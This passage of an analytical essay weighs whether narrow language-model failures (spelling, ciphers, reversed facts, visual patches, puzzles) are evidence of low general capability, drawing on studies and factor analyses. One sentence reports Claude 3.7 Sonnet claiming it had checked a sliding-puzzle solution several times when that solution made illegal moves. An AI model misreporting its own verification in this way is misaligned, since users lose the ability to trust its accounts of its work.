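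| Multiple choice, other subjects | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Questions without answer options, and text completion | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Bolmo scores 21.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on CUTE. The middle column shows that 16 of those points came without any change to the input, and switching to bytes added the other 5.7. If we compared only Olmo 3 with Bolmo, the whole gain would appear to come from the switch to bytes.

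The effects of practice and access to letters depend on each other, so it would be wrong to conclude that practice matters three times as much. Minixhofer and colleagues observed that their byte-level models did not learn about letters in such a short training run without the letter tasks. So bytes alone would have added little, while practice alone added 16 points and both together added nearly 22. Bolmo is also a hybrid, which may have kept its score down.

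The control is just as useful for interpreting the general scores. Bolmo scores 6.4 points lower than Olmo 3 in mathematics, but the token-based control lost 5.5 points from the further training, so switching from tokens to bytes can account for at most about one point of the drop.

An 8-billion-parameter pair shows more starkly that access to letters may not be enough. AU-Net, which Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Bytes to Ideas*, reads bytes and pools them into words. Videau and colleagues trained it on the same web text as a token-based model of similar size. These are some of their scores on CUTE:

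| Task | Token-based | AU-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Join separated letters into a word | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Replace a letter | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| Insert a letter | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Swap letters | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Swap words | 5.5% | 3.3% |

AU-Net had access to the letters and could write them out, but it was almost as bad at swapping them as the token-based model. Both models were nearly as bad at swapping whole words as at swapping letters, so the difficulty seems to be in swapping itself or in following the instruction. The two also had similar scores on general benchmarks, with AU-Net slightly ahead on most (51.1% against 49.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions).

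Two models that receive text in the same way can fail at the same task for different reasons. The token-based model that Wang and colleagues tested swapped letters correctly only 4% of the time, but it could swap words, so the tokenizer explains its failure. The tokenizer is probably not the cause for the token-based model here, which swapped letters correctly 1.6% of the time and couldn't swap words either. Someone who saw only the letter-swapping scores would probably blame the tokenizer for both.

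General capability doesn't make up for the missing practice either. The 200-million-parameter byte-level model that swapped letters almost perfectly scored 29.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. AU-Net scored 51.1% and could hardly swap letters at all. (The two studies do not score MMLU in exactly the same way, but the difference is far too large for that to matter.)

### Teaching a model what its tokens contain

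Unlike the remedies so far, which replaced the tokens, *STOCHASTOK* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) kept them and changed what the model could learn about them. Its method, StochasTok, first cuts the training text into tokens as usual. It then picks a token at random and, where possible, replaces it with two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary that together spell the same thing. It does this about once for every ten tokens in the text. The word "example" may then appear as a single token in one place and as "exam" and "ple" in another, so the model can learn that both spell the same word.

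Sims and colleagues tried this on a model with 50 million parameters. They then turned off the random splitting and taught the model letter games using ordinary tokens. One game asks which of the words "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's, which is closer to the strawberry question than anything in CUTE. The model quickly became almost perfect at the games. A model with ordinary training, taught the same games in the same way, never reached high accuracy. The two models did about equally well on standard language benchmarks.

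The model also seems to have learned something more general than the answers. In some of the games, it had to find the word that contains a given string. During practice the string was never longer than half the word, but the model did almost as well when Sims and colleagues tested it on longer ones. A model with ordinary training did much worse on the longer strings than on the ones it had practised.

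The fix also works when applied late in training. Sims and colleagues trained a model normally for 30,000 steps, then for 2,000 more with random splitting, after which it could learn the games nearly perfectly. Another 2,000 steps with ordinary tokens did not have this effect.

The successful models received whole tokens when they played the games, just like the models that failed, so "it can't see the letters" is not quite the right explanation of the original failure. The result fits the argument by Rabe and colleagues that ordinary text is an inefficient way to learn what tokens contain.

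The corrected explanation gives the model's defenders slightly less support, because all token-based models receive tokens but some will have learned more spelling than others. *The strawberry problem* (Cosma and colleagues, 2025) studies how letter skills emerge in token-based models. Minixhofer and colleagues cite it for the hypothesis that models acquire these skills mainly through scale, meaning more parameters and more training text. This could explain why Olmo 3 scored 56.9 on CUTE while three earlier byte-level models of about the same size scored only 50.8 to 54.2, since Olmo 3 had probably trained on much more text. On this view, a model learns spelling sooner from bytes, but a token-based model also learns it if it is large enough and trains on enough text.

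The pairs from October 2026 fit this. The smallest token-based model spelled 52% of words correctly and the largest 82%, while the byte-level models were close to 100% at every size. Since scale also raises general capability, poor spelling is somewhat more common in weaker models. A model's failure to learn to spell its tokens is therefore mild evidence of lower general capability, but its use of tokens is not.

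Sims and colleagues also found an effect outside word games, on multi-digit addition. The model with random splitting reached near-perfect accuracy, even when the digits were grouped in ways absent from its training, while the model with ordinary tokens improved only slowly. So lacking information about what tokens contain affects at least one skill that matters much more than spelling. But all of these models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters, and large models can add without random splitting.

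### Spelling the word out and running code

Users can't retrain a chatbot, but they can ask it to spell a word before working on it. The scores for the October 2026 pairs suggest how much this might help. The largest token-based model spelled 82% of words correctly, swapped letters correctly in 90% of random strings, and joined 82% of separated letters back into the right word. If it did these things in turn, with independent errors, it would succeed about

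0.82 × 0.90 × 0.82 ≈ 0.60

of the time, compared with 0.18 when it had to give the answer at once. For the smallest token-based model the same sum gives 0.18 instead of 0.04. This is only a rough estimate, because swapping letters in a random string stands in for swapping letters that the model has already spelled out. But it shows how a model can have all the skills that a task needs and still fail when it has no room to use them one after another.

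The estimate also shows the limits of the workaround, which depends on the model spelling correctly. It mainly helps models that have learned how words are spelled. If a model makes a mistake while spelling, it will use the wrong letters in the steps that follow, however carefully it carries them out.

Some writing systems don't present this obstacle. Edman and Fraser cite a 2025 study in which token-based models scored near 100% on letter tasks in Amharic, although they had seen almost no Amharic in training. Tokenizers usually have no merged chunks for the Amharic script, so the text probably reaches the model as single bytes. If so, this is unusually good evidence that tokens cause the trouble in English, because the same model, given no hints, does well or badly depending on how the tokenizer splits the text.

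Running code produces the right answer without improving the model's own ability to count, because the program does the counting. If a model can write such a program but doesn't, giving it text as bytes or training it on letters would not fix that.

### After a fix

Developers can repair an embarrassing failure with little targeted training. Letter tasks made up 0.04% of the text in Olmo 3's further training, and the model's score on CUTE rose by 16 points, while its average fell in each of the five other categories in the table. Someone who followed only the letter scores would have thought the model had become much more capable. If the original errors were weak evidence about general capability, so is their disappearance, and a company that dismissed the failure as a quirk can't consistently advertise the repair as progress.

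It is easier to check how far a repair extends. Minixhofer and colleagues kept the words in the CUTE test out of their practice material, so Olmo 3 could not have memorized the answers. The practice was also entirely in English, yet the model's score on a version of the test in other languages rose from 55.1 to 69.2. The model seems to have learned a real skill, which it would not have gained by memorizing the answer to the strawberry question.

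A successful repair shows that the failure could be separated from the rest of what the model does. So a model can fail at handling letters without lacking something that all its other abilities need. A repair doesn't show that the model is strong, because the weakest models in these studies were just as easy to repair.

There is also less evidence for the models people argue about. The matched pairs have at most about 8 billion parameters, and some of the general benchmarks are so hard for them that the scores could fail to show a real difference. The largest byte-level model in the October 2026 study got only 39% on MMLU. Minixhofer and colleagues noted in December 2025 that all the leading language models still used tokens, so there was no byte-level counterpart to compare with a leading model.

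Average scores can also hide harm done by tokens. When Wang and colleagues connected their 3-billion-parameter models to an image encoder, the byte-level model scored 42.4% on a test of reading text in pictures, compared with 34.7% for the token-based one. AU-Net averaged 24.6 on a standard measure of translation quality when translating 23 languages into English, compared with 20.9 for its token-based counterpart. Many of these languages were barely present in its training text. Its advantage was largest for regional languages such as Occitan and Venetian, which share much of their spelling with more widely spoken related languages. Question sets in English would not have detected either difference, so similar general scores are good evidence that tokens do little harm on the tasks being averaged, but weaker evidence about other tasks.

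## Explained failures whose causes affect many tasks

Replacing tokens with bytes made small models much better at tasks that involve letters but barely changed their general scores, so tokens seem to harm mainly spelling. Other failures have equally good explanations, but their causes affect far more tasks.

### Answers that are unlikely as text

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The rule is the same whatever the message says, so a person who can decode one message should be able to decode any other, however odd. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, as it was in 2023, decoded 51% of messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but 13% when the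 answer was a jumble, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

They had predicted this because a model spends most of its training on autoregression, or predicting the next word, and they expected that to affect even tasks where probability should be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, lists eleven effects with this kind of origin, including sensitivity to tokenization. Because the prediction came before the tests, the explanation is more credible than one devised after a failure.

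The prediction rests on Bayes's theorem. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

Here P(input | output) is how well an answer fits the coded message, and P(output) is how common the answer is as text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common that answer is. If the decoder is imperfect, some wrong answers have a fit above zero, and the more common ones then have an advantage.

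In one test, the correct answer was that some names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 answered that they "were changed". This can happen if, to use invented figures, the coded message has a fit of 0.9 with "chanted" and only 0.02 with "changed", but "changed" is 1,000 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives "changed" a score of 20 and "chanted" a score of 0.9, so the model chooses "changed". If a better decoder gives "changed" a fit of only 0.0002, its score falls to 0.2 and the model chooses "chanted". A better decoder therefore makes fewer of these mistakes, but it has the same preference for common text and will still make them when the message is hard enough. When GPT-4 could barely decode the cipher, it sometimes produced famous quotations. It decoded one message with a shift of 10 as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

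McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Task | Probable answer or common version | Improbable answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Models also do better on tasks that appear often in their training text, which is why the Pig Latin scores cover both a common set of rules and a rare one. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts on the web, and under 3% with every other shift. It did reasonably well at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

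Tokens explain little of this, because the models passed a test on the spelling of their tokens, and arithmetic on ordinary numbers doesn't depend on letters hidden inside tokens. Counting also fits this pattern, since the models' accuracy at counting the words in a list often jumped at multiples of ten, which are common in text. This resembles the preference for even answers that Ait Hou and colleagues found in several models.

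Reasoning in writing helps but does not remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the same tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. o1 decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable.

The strength of a failure as evidence depends on its cause, as a comparison of o1 with GPT-4 shows. Suppose we have one of the two models and don't know which. On an ordinary sentence, GPT-4 fails 49% of the time and o1 8%, so a failure is about 6 times as likely if the model is GPT-4. On an improbable sentence, the rates are 87% and 53%, so a failure is only about 1.6 times as likely with GPT-4 and is much weaker evidence of which model we have. These ratios are rough because the two studies may not have grouped the sentences in the same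 way.

A model may fail to decode a cipher because the correct answer is improbable text. This cause can affect almost any task, since every answer is more or less probable as text. A model that turns "chanted" into "changed" might also "correct" an unusual clause when it copies a contract. Anyone who defends a model with this explanation has to expect errors wherever the right answer is unusual.

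The weakness can be present even when accuracy is nearly perfect. When o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, it was correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens. It also sorted lists into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order about equally well, but when McCoy and colleagues used only words beginning with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order.

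*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tests two small models by having them guess the shift behind random strings of letters. A random string hides no message, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model. *Rashid* (2026) describes a much harder test, in which a model had to identify the language of a text written in a cipher it did not know. It consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. We would expect this if a model falls back on the most common answer when it can't read the evidence. The failure to break the cipher is weaker evidence of low capability, since few people could break it either.

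### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even with ten tries at each question and only one correct answer required.

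Outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, so "The Reversal Curse" also tested models trained on facts about made-up people. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but the name and description were always in the same order. After training on sentences like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it almost never did, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. A much smaller version of GPT-3 also scored near zero when the order was reversed.

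Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 can reverse a fact when the fact is in the prompt, so its failure to reverse facts learned in training comes from how it learns from text, not from an inability to do elementary logic. When a model trains on "A is B", it learns to make B more probable after A, but nothing in that sentence trains it to produce A after B.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) was an early attempt to trace the problem partly to this training objective. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reported that BERT was immune to the reversal curse. BERT is an older kind of model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides.

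Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry ran the best test of this explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). They trained models to fill in hidden words in facts about invented celebrities, then asked for the facts in reverse. BERT got 86.4% right, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained in a similar way, got 45.0%. When they repeated the training without ever hiding A, so neither model had to produce it, both scores fell to zero. The same happened on two other sets of facts.

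Coda-Forno and colleagues found that in the models that could answer in reverse, the patterns of activity for "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart. These models seem to have stored each direction separately, rather than storing one fact that they could use both ways. Training of this kind fixes the reversal failure but may leave the model just as poor at drawing other simple consequences from what it has learned.

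Other explanations concern how models represent a person or thing. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) suggests that a model represents the same person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the thing to be predicted, and mixes up its representations of different people. The training objective could still be to blame, since it could produce these representations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a cure that keeps ordinary next-word prediction and only adds a certain kind of sentence to the training data, which worked even in a model with a single layer. So next-word prediction makes the curse likely with ordinary text, but not unavoidable.

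Training on more text does little to fix the reversal curse, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They also trained models on text with its word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed questions. With the same data but more computation, this method also raised scores on standard tests, which we would not expect if the cause affected only trick questions.

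We can use GPT-4's scores to estimate how much this failure lowers its accuracy. On facts about parents that it could state in the usual direction, it would answer about 93% of questions correctly if one in ten were reversed, and about 67% if half were. The loss depends on how people ask, and someone who starts with a description and wants a name may encounter the failure often.

A reversed question is a fair test only if the original fact determines the answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, Tom Cruise is an actor, but "Tom Cruise" is only one of many correct answers when someone is asked to name an actor. Berglund and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

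Newer work suggests that models often store the reversed fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can recognize reversed answers that they fail to produce, and that thinking before answering can help. One possible reason thinking helps is that a model asked to name the son of Tom Cruise's mother can guess "Tom Cruise", recall his mother's name, and check that it matches the name in the question. This works only if the model thinks of the right candidate.

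*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning lets models recall facts that they almost never produce without it, even over many attempts. Recalling related facts helped, and so did simply having more tokens in which to compute. But when a model made up a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. The reversal curse is therefore weak evidence about what a current model can do when it can reason first or read a web page. It still matters when the model must answer immediately from memory, or doesn't realize that there is something to look for.

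### Edits that change nothing

The claim that tokenization harms reasoning in general needs stronger evidence than it has received. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) gave open models news articles with some words in brackets and told them to replace only those words. Over more than 11,000 trials, the models often failed to replace a word, and in some of these cases they returned the same spelling in different tokens. "Unbelievable", for instance, could go in as token 66917 and come out as the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable".

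Ayoobi and colleagues call these cases phantom edits. They argue that the model "believes" it has replaced the word because the tokens have changed, and conclude that some apparent failures of reasoning start in the tokenizer. But nobody asked the models what they had changed. Ayoobi and colleagues infer the belief from the tokens, and a model that simply copied the word might produce the same tokens.

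The brackets make this a serious possibility. Many tokenizers include the space before a word in its token, so the same word gets a different token when it directly follows an opening bracket. If a model ignores the instruction and copies the word without the brackets, the token can change even though the model never attempted an edit. For Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits changed one single token to another, and Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this largely to pairs that differ only in the leading space.

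The study lacks a simple control in which the models copy the articles and remove the brackets without replacing anything. If the tokens changed just as often in that control, there would be no reason to call the changes mistaken edits.

In one experiment, the researchers prevented the models from producing the offending tokens. Phantom edits then fell to between 0 and 5%, and the models made more real replacements. This shows that they could find suitable words, so they did not fail for lack of vocabulary. But anything that stops a model from repeating a word will push it towards another one, whatever caused the repetition, so the result doesn't identify that cause.

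The larger models were not reliably better, which Ayoobi and colleagues take as a sign that size is not the main limit on performance. That is a reason to give these failures little weight when we compare the models, but it doesn't show that the tokenizer caused them. They also propose a better test for later work: change the tokens of an arithmetic problem without changing its text, and see whether the answer changes. Until someone does this with a range of problems, the study is weak evidence that tokenization harms reasoning. GPT-5's errors in adding long numbers depend on how the digits group into threes, so they are better evidence of harm outside spelling, though only for arithmetic.

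### Pictures in patches

Models that accept pictures have a limitation similar to the one tokens cause. Software cuts the picture into square patches, and each patch becomes a list of numbers that the model processes much like a token. Some of OpenAI's models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Each list then represents 1,024 pixels, so a detail a few pixels wide can get lost.

The position of the patches also matters. If a picture of a chessboard is 400 pixels wide, each square is 50 pixels wide, and many patches contain parts of two or more squares. If we enlarge the picture to 512 pixels, each square is 64 pixels wide and fills exactly four patches. A model that misplaces a bishop only in the smaller picture probably had trouble seeing it. If the model also makes illegal moves when we give it the position as text, patches can't be the whole explanation.

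This obstacle affects games, diagrams, visual puzzles and any other visual task in which small details matter. In the early Pokémon games, for example, the player can cut down certain small trees. A model that keeps walking into one may be bad at planning, or may have failed to distinguish it from the other trees. Each map square is 16 pixels wide on the original screen, so doubling the image's width and height would make each square fill one patch. If the model then found its way, we would have learned something about its vision but little about its planning.

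In an online debate about this problem, some people argued that a zoom tool would solve it. The model could enlarge any part of a picture, until a single pixel filled a patch if necessary, and any remaining failure would be due to a lack of intelligence. The same idea works for text, where the tool would return "strawberry" as separate letters. OpenAI's o3 could already zoom in on pictures in 2025.

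Others replied that most of what we see doesn't break down into parts as neatly as a word does into letters. No single pixel shows that a tree can be cut down, and shapes and colours depend on the relationships among many pixels. A model also has to locate the relevant area before it can zoom in. Even then, a model that learned from coarse patches may not be able to interpret finer ones, just as people who gain sight through surgery don't immediately see normally.

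A defender of the tool answered that people also take in most scenes as wholes and look closely only when they need to. This reply is fair when the model knows which detail it needs, such as the square a bishop stands on, but less convincing when the model has to notice something it wasn't looking for. An experiment could separate these cases by telling a model where to zoom on half the trials and letting it decide on the rest. If the model succeeded only when told, seeing the detail would no longer be the obstacle, but the model would still fail the task when it had to choose where to look.

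### When explained failures add up

Each failure so far has had its own explanation, and a critic may find it suspicious that so many explanations are needed. Kaj Sotala argued along these lines in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. The post collects mistakes that are surprising given what else the models could do.

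One example is a sliding puzzle written out as text. Six pieces on a three-by-three grid had to reach new positions in as few moves as possible, moving only into neighbouring empty squares. In the solution from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a piece vanished, reappeared and made an illegal move, although the model's reasoning included a claim that it had checked the solution several times. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave the minimum as 30 moves, but 15 are enough. No solution can be shorter, as a reply to the post points out, because the pieces start a total of 15 squares from their targets, counting along rows and columns.

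Other models kept losing at tic-tac-toe in the same way, or asked a user several questions after being told to ask one at a time. In a story set in a world where most people are centuries old, Claude gave a young character "centuries" of experience. In another story, a character left her jacket in a closet and later touched an item in the jacket's pocket.

Many of these mistakes have a possible explanation. For example, a grid is hard to follow in plain text, and most fiction portrays small children as more insightful than they really are. Sotala doubts that fixing the mistakes one by one would help, because together they suggest that the models are bad at generalizing, or applying what they have learned to unfamiliar tasks. On this view, the models lack something needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have to cope with new kinds of problems.

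It can be useful to count how many of a model's failures have been explained away. If five separate explanations are independent and each has a 0.7 chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. Someone who accepts all five because each is more likely right than wrong will usually have accepted at least one that is wrong.

The failures themselves are harder to count, because a list of failures leaves out the successes. Suppose a model that generalizes well fails 5% of tasks that it ought to manage, and one that generalizes badly fails 20%. We fix 20 tasks in advance and see four failures. The likelihood ratio is

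(0.20<sup>4</sup> × 0.80<sup>16</sup>) / (0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 16,

which is strong evidence of poor generalization. With one failure in 20, the ratio is about 0.15, so the evidence favours good generalization by more than six to one. Four failures from an unknown number of attempts could mean either.

The calculation also assumes that a given model's failures are independent. Sotala's own diagnosis, that models apply a familiar pattern without checking whether it fits, suggests that many are not. Giving a young character centuries of experience looks much like turning "chanted" into "changed", since in both cases the model replaced the right thing with the usual one. If one habit causes ten failures, they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. But that habit would affect puzzles, stories, instructions and code, so it would be a serious limitation. The accumulated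 failures are therefore more convincing as evidence that a cause affects many tasks than as a count of separate failures.

Sotala adds that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, because companies could easily train models on them. This is nearly right for those exact tasks, but it can't be right for new tasks of the same kind. If failing those counts against a model, passing them has to count in its favour. In the example, each success has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. One success is weak evidence, but 20 in a row give a ratio of about 0.03.

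Some replies to the post compared the failures to optical illusions, which reveal something about how people see but don't show that they see badly in general. Another reply noted that people are also poor at applying what they have learned. When psychologists teach students to solve a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the students often seem not to use what they learned. These comparisons weaken the argument because they show that a generally able system can have such failures, but they don't show whether the models have many more of them.

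The exchange also changed Sotala's mind about models trained to reason in writing. In the original post, Sotala was 70% confident that such models would not change the overall picture. During the discussion, Sotala realized that a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was strange or contradicted something earlier. This habit could catch most of the mistakes in the stories, and similar checks could help with instructions, so Sotala's confidence fell to 30% at most. If a single general remedy repairs many failures, that is good evidence that they had a common cause and that the cause was not built into this kind of model.

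Results reported in the replies were mixed:

| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Sliding puzzle | Wrote a search program and solved it |
| o4-mini | Sliding puzzle | Found a valid solution in 15 moves |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sliding puzzle | Described a search, did not run it, and answered 23 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | Tic-tac-toe | Lost in the familiar way |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | Tic-tac-toe | Blocked the trap and won |
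| Claude Opus 4 | Checking that messages had at most ten sentences | Objected to messages with fewer than ten |

One commenter observed that people have often declared some failure a basic limit of language models, only for new models to overcome it within months. Sotala answered that each new generation had also shown new failures of the same general kind. Both can be true, since old failures can disappear while new ones turn up. To settle the matter, we would need to know how often models fail on fresh tasks and whether that rate is falling. The first commenter was working on such a test, using randomly generated systems that could not have been in the training data.

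The argument from accumulation succeeds if a model fails a large share of tasks chosen in advance and keeps failing after we remove the suspected causes. For the sliding puzzle, this would mean giving the model room to reason and a clear view of the grid. Systems whose ability is not in doubt should also rarely fail in the same way under the same conditions. The 2025 post does not meet this standard, because it reports no success rate and some of the failures it describes disappeared when the model had a better method. When Sotala asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general before giving it the actual one, Claude named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. Claude knew a good method but didn't use it until it was made to think about methods. This points to a problem that affects many tasks but is narrower than an inability to generalize.

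Sotala also expected models to keep improving at benchmarks, mathematics and programming while producing few new results. The proofs of autumn 2026, including that of the Unique Games Conjecture, are evidence against this. They are weaker evidence outside mathematics, because Sotala had expected the most progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, and a proof checker can't test whether a model writing a story has kept track of a character's jacket being in the closet.

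## Whether narrow tasks track general scores across models

A failure is evidence of low general capability only if weak models fail that way more often than strong ones. The worked examples used invented failure rates, but researchers can measure the real ones by testing many models on letter tasks and a wide range of other tasks. They can then check whether the models that do badly on letter tasks also do badly on the rest. Psychologists have studied people this way for more than a century, and several groups have now applied these methods to language models.

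### Finding a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this. In statistical terms, this general factor is the one dimension that accounts for most of the differences in test scores among people, or among models.

Extracting it starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Some tests have more widely spread scores than others, so we rescale each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then we look for weights w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>K</sub>, whose squares add up to 1, that make the weighted total

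G = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub>z<sub>K</sub>

vary as much as possible from one model to the next. Here z<sub>1</sub> is a model's rescaled score on test 1. Statisticians call G the first principal component. Each of the K tests has a variance of 1, so dividing the variance of G by K gives the share of all the differences that G accounts for.

If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the weights come out equal and the share is

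(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance in their scores. It would account for 20% even if the tests were unrelated, so we should compare its share with 1/K, where K is the number of tests, and not with zero.

We can't infer anything about tests outside the table from a high share. Suppose G accounts for 90% of the variance in five tests, and we add a letter test unrelated to them. The total variance goes from 5 to 6, G still accounts for 4.5 of it, and the share is 75%. That would look like a strong general factor, even though one of the six tests is unrelated to it.

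Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models and 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% for people. (The formula above would give 75%. Ilić and Gignac used a kind of factor analysis that sets aside part of each test's variance as error or as peculiar to a few tests, so their figure is lower.)

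The choice of tests partly explains why these correlations are so strong. Three of the 12 tests were made from different subjects in the same exam, MMLU, and correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are almost one test counted three times. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than for people.

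In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They worried that such benchmarks mostly measure the same thing, and that models with high scores still do poorly on tasks people find trivial. So they gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to assess basic skills. The models had to complete a grid of patterns, search boxes for hidden objects without repeating themselves, and work out a card-sorting rule that changed without warning.

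On the whole, basic skills tracked general scores. The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. The exception was the grid test with pictures, which correlated with that average at only 0.09. Both figures are imprecise because only ten models were tested. The 0.86 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.50 to 0.97, and the 0.09 with one from about −0.57 to 0.68.

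The picture format itself seems to have made the tasks harder for models. GPT-5's score on one version of the box search rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no new information. People did better with pictures, getting 81% of the grids right as pictures and about 44% as text. The pictured grids may therefore have been hard for strong and weak models alike, and a failure that both share is little evidence about general capability. Still, across six models, scores on the pictured grids correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, so the grids did measure something consistent.

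### Size, date and shared text

Release date can make models' scores on different tests correlate, because later models tend to be better at everything. Children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly for a similar reason, since both increase with age. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer then estimated how fast each score rose with release date and subtracted that trend. The component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, which suggests that release date had inflated the shared factor but did not account for most of it.

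Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict.

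Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In a simple analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns's preferred analysis added size and a curved relationship between ability and score, and its largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But adding only the curve gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%. So the curve seems to have split the dominant factor, and the drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is stronger evidence about size.

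A small calculation shows what this could do to a letter task. Suppose letter scores correlate with general scores at 0.6, and both correlate with size at 0.7. Among models of the same size, the correlation between letters and general scores is then

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22.

Which figure matters depends on whether we know the model's size. If we don't, bad spelling in its output is a clue that the model is small, and therefore probably weak. Once we know the size, we learn nothing more about it from the spelling, so only the 0.22 figure applies.

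Shared training text is harder to remove. Most models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, so a model that has learned more from them will know more history and more chemistry, and may have seen more of the test questions. Companies also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which can raise several scores together. Krakauer lists both as ways that tests on models differ from tests on people.

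A general factor may not be a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, unrelated skills, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. If one test draws on a random fraction p of the skills and another on a fraction q, and all the skills matter equally, the correlation is √(pq). Two broad tests that each use 70% of the skills would correlate at 0.7. A letter task that used 5% would correlate with either test at only about 0.19. If Thomson was right, a narrow task predicts general capability poorly because it draws on few skills, whether or not anyone has explained the failures.

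### A weaker factor among recent models?

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four of the benchmarks. Krakauer shuffled the scores thousands of times to see what chance alone could produce. The last column gives the share that was exceeded in 5% of the shuffles.

| Released | Models | Share explained by one component | Share exceeded by chance one time in twenty |
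|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |
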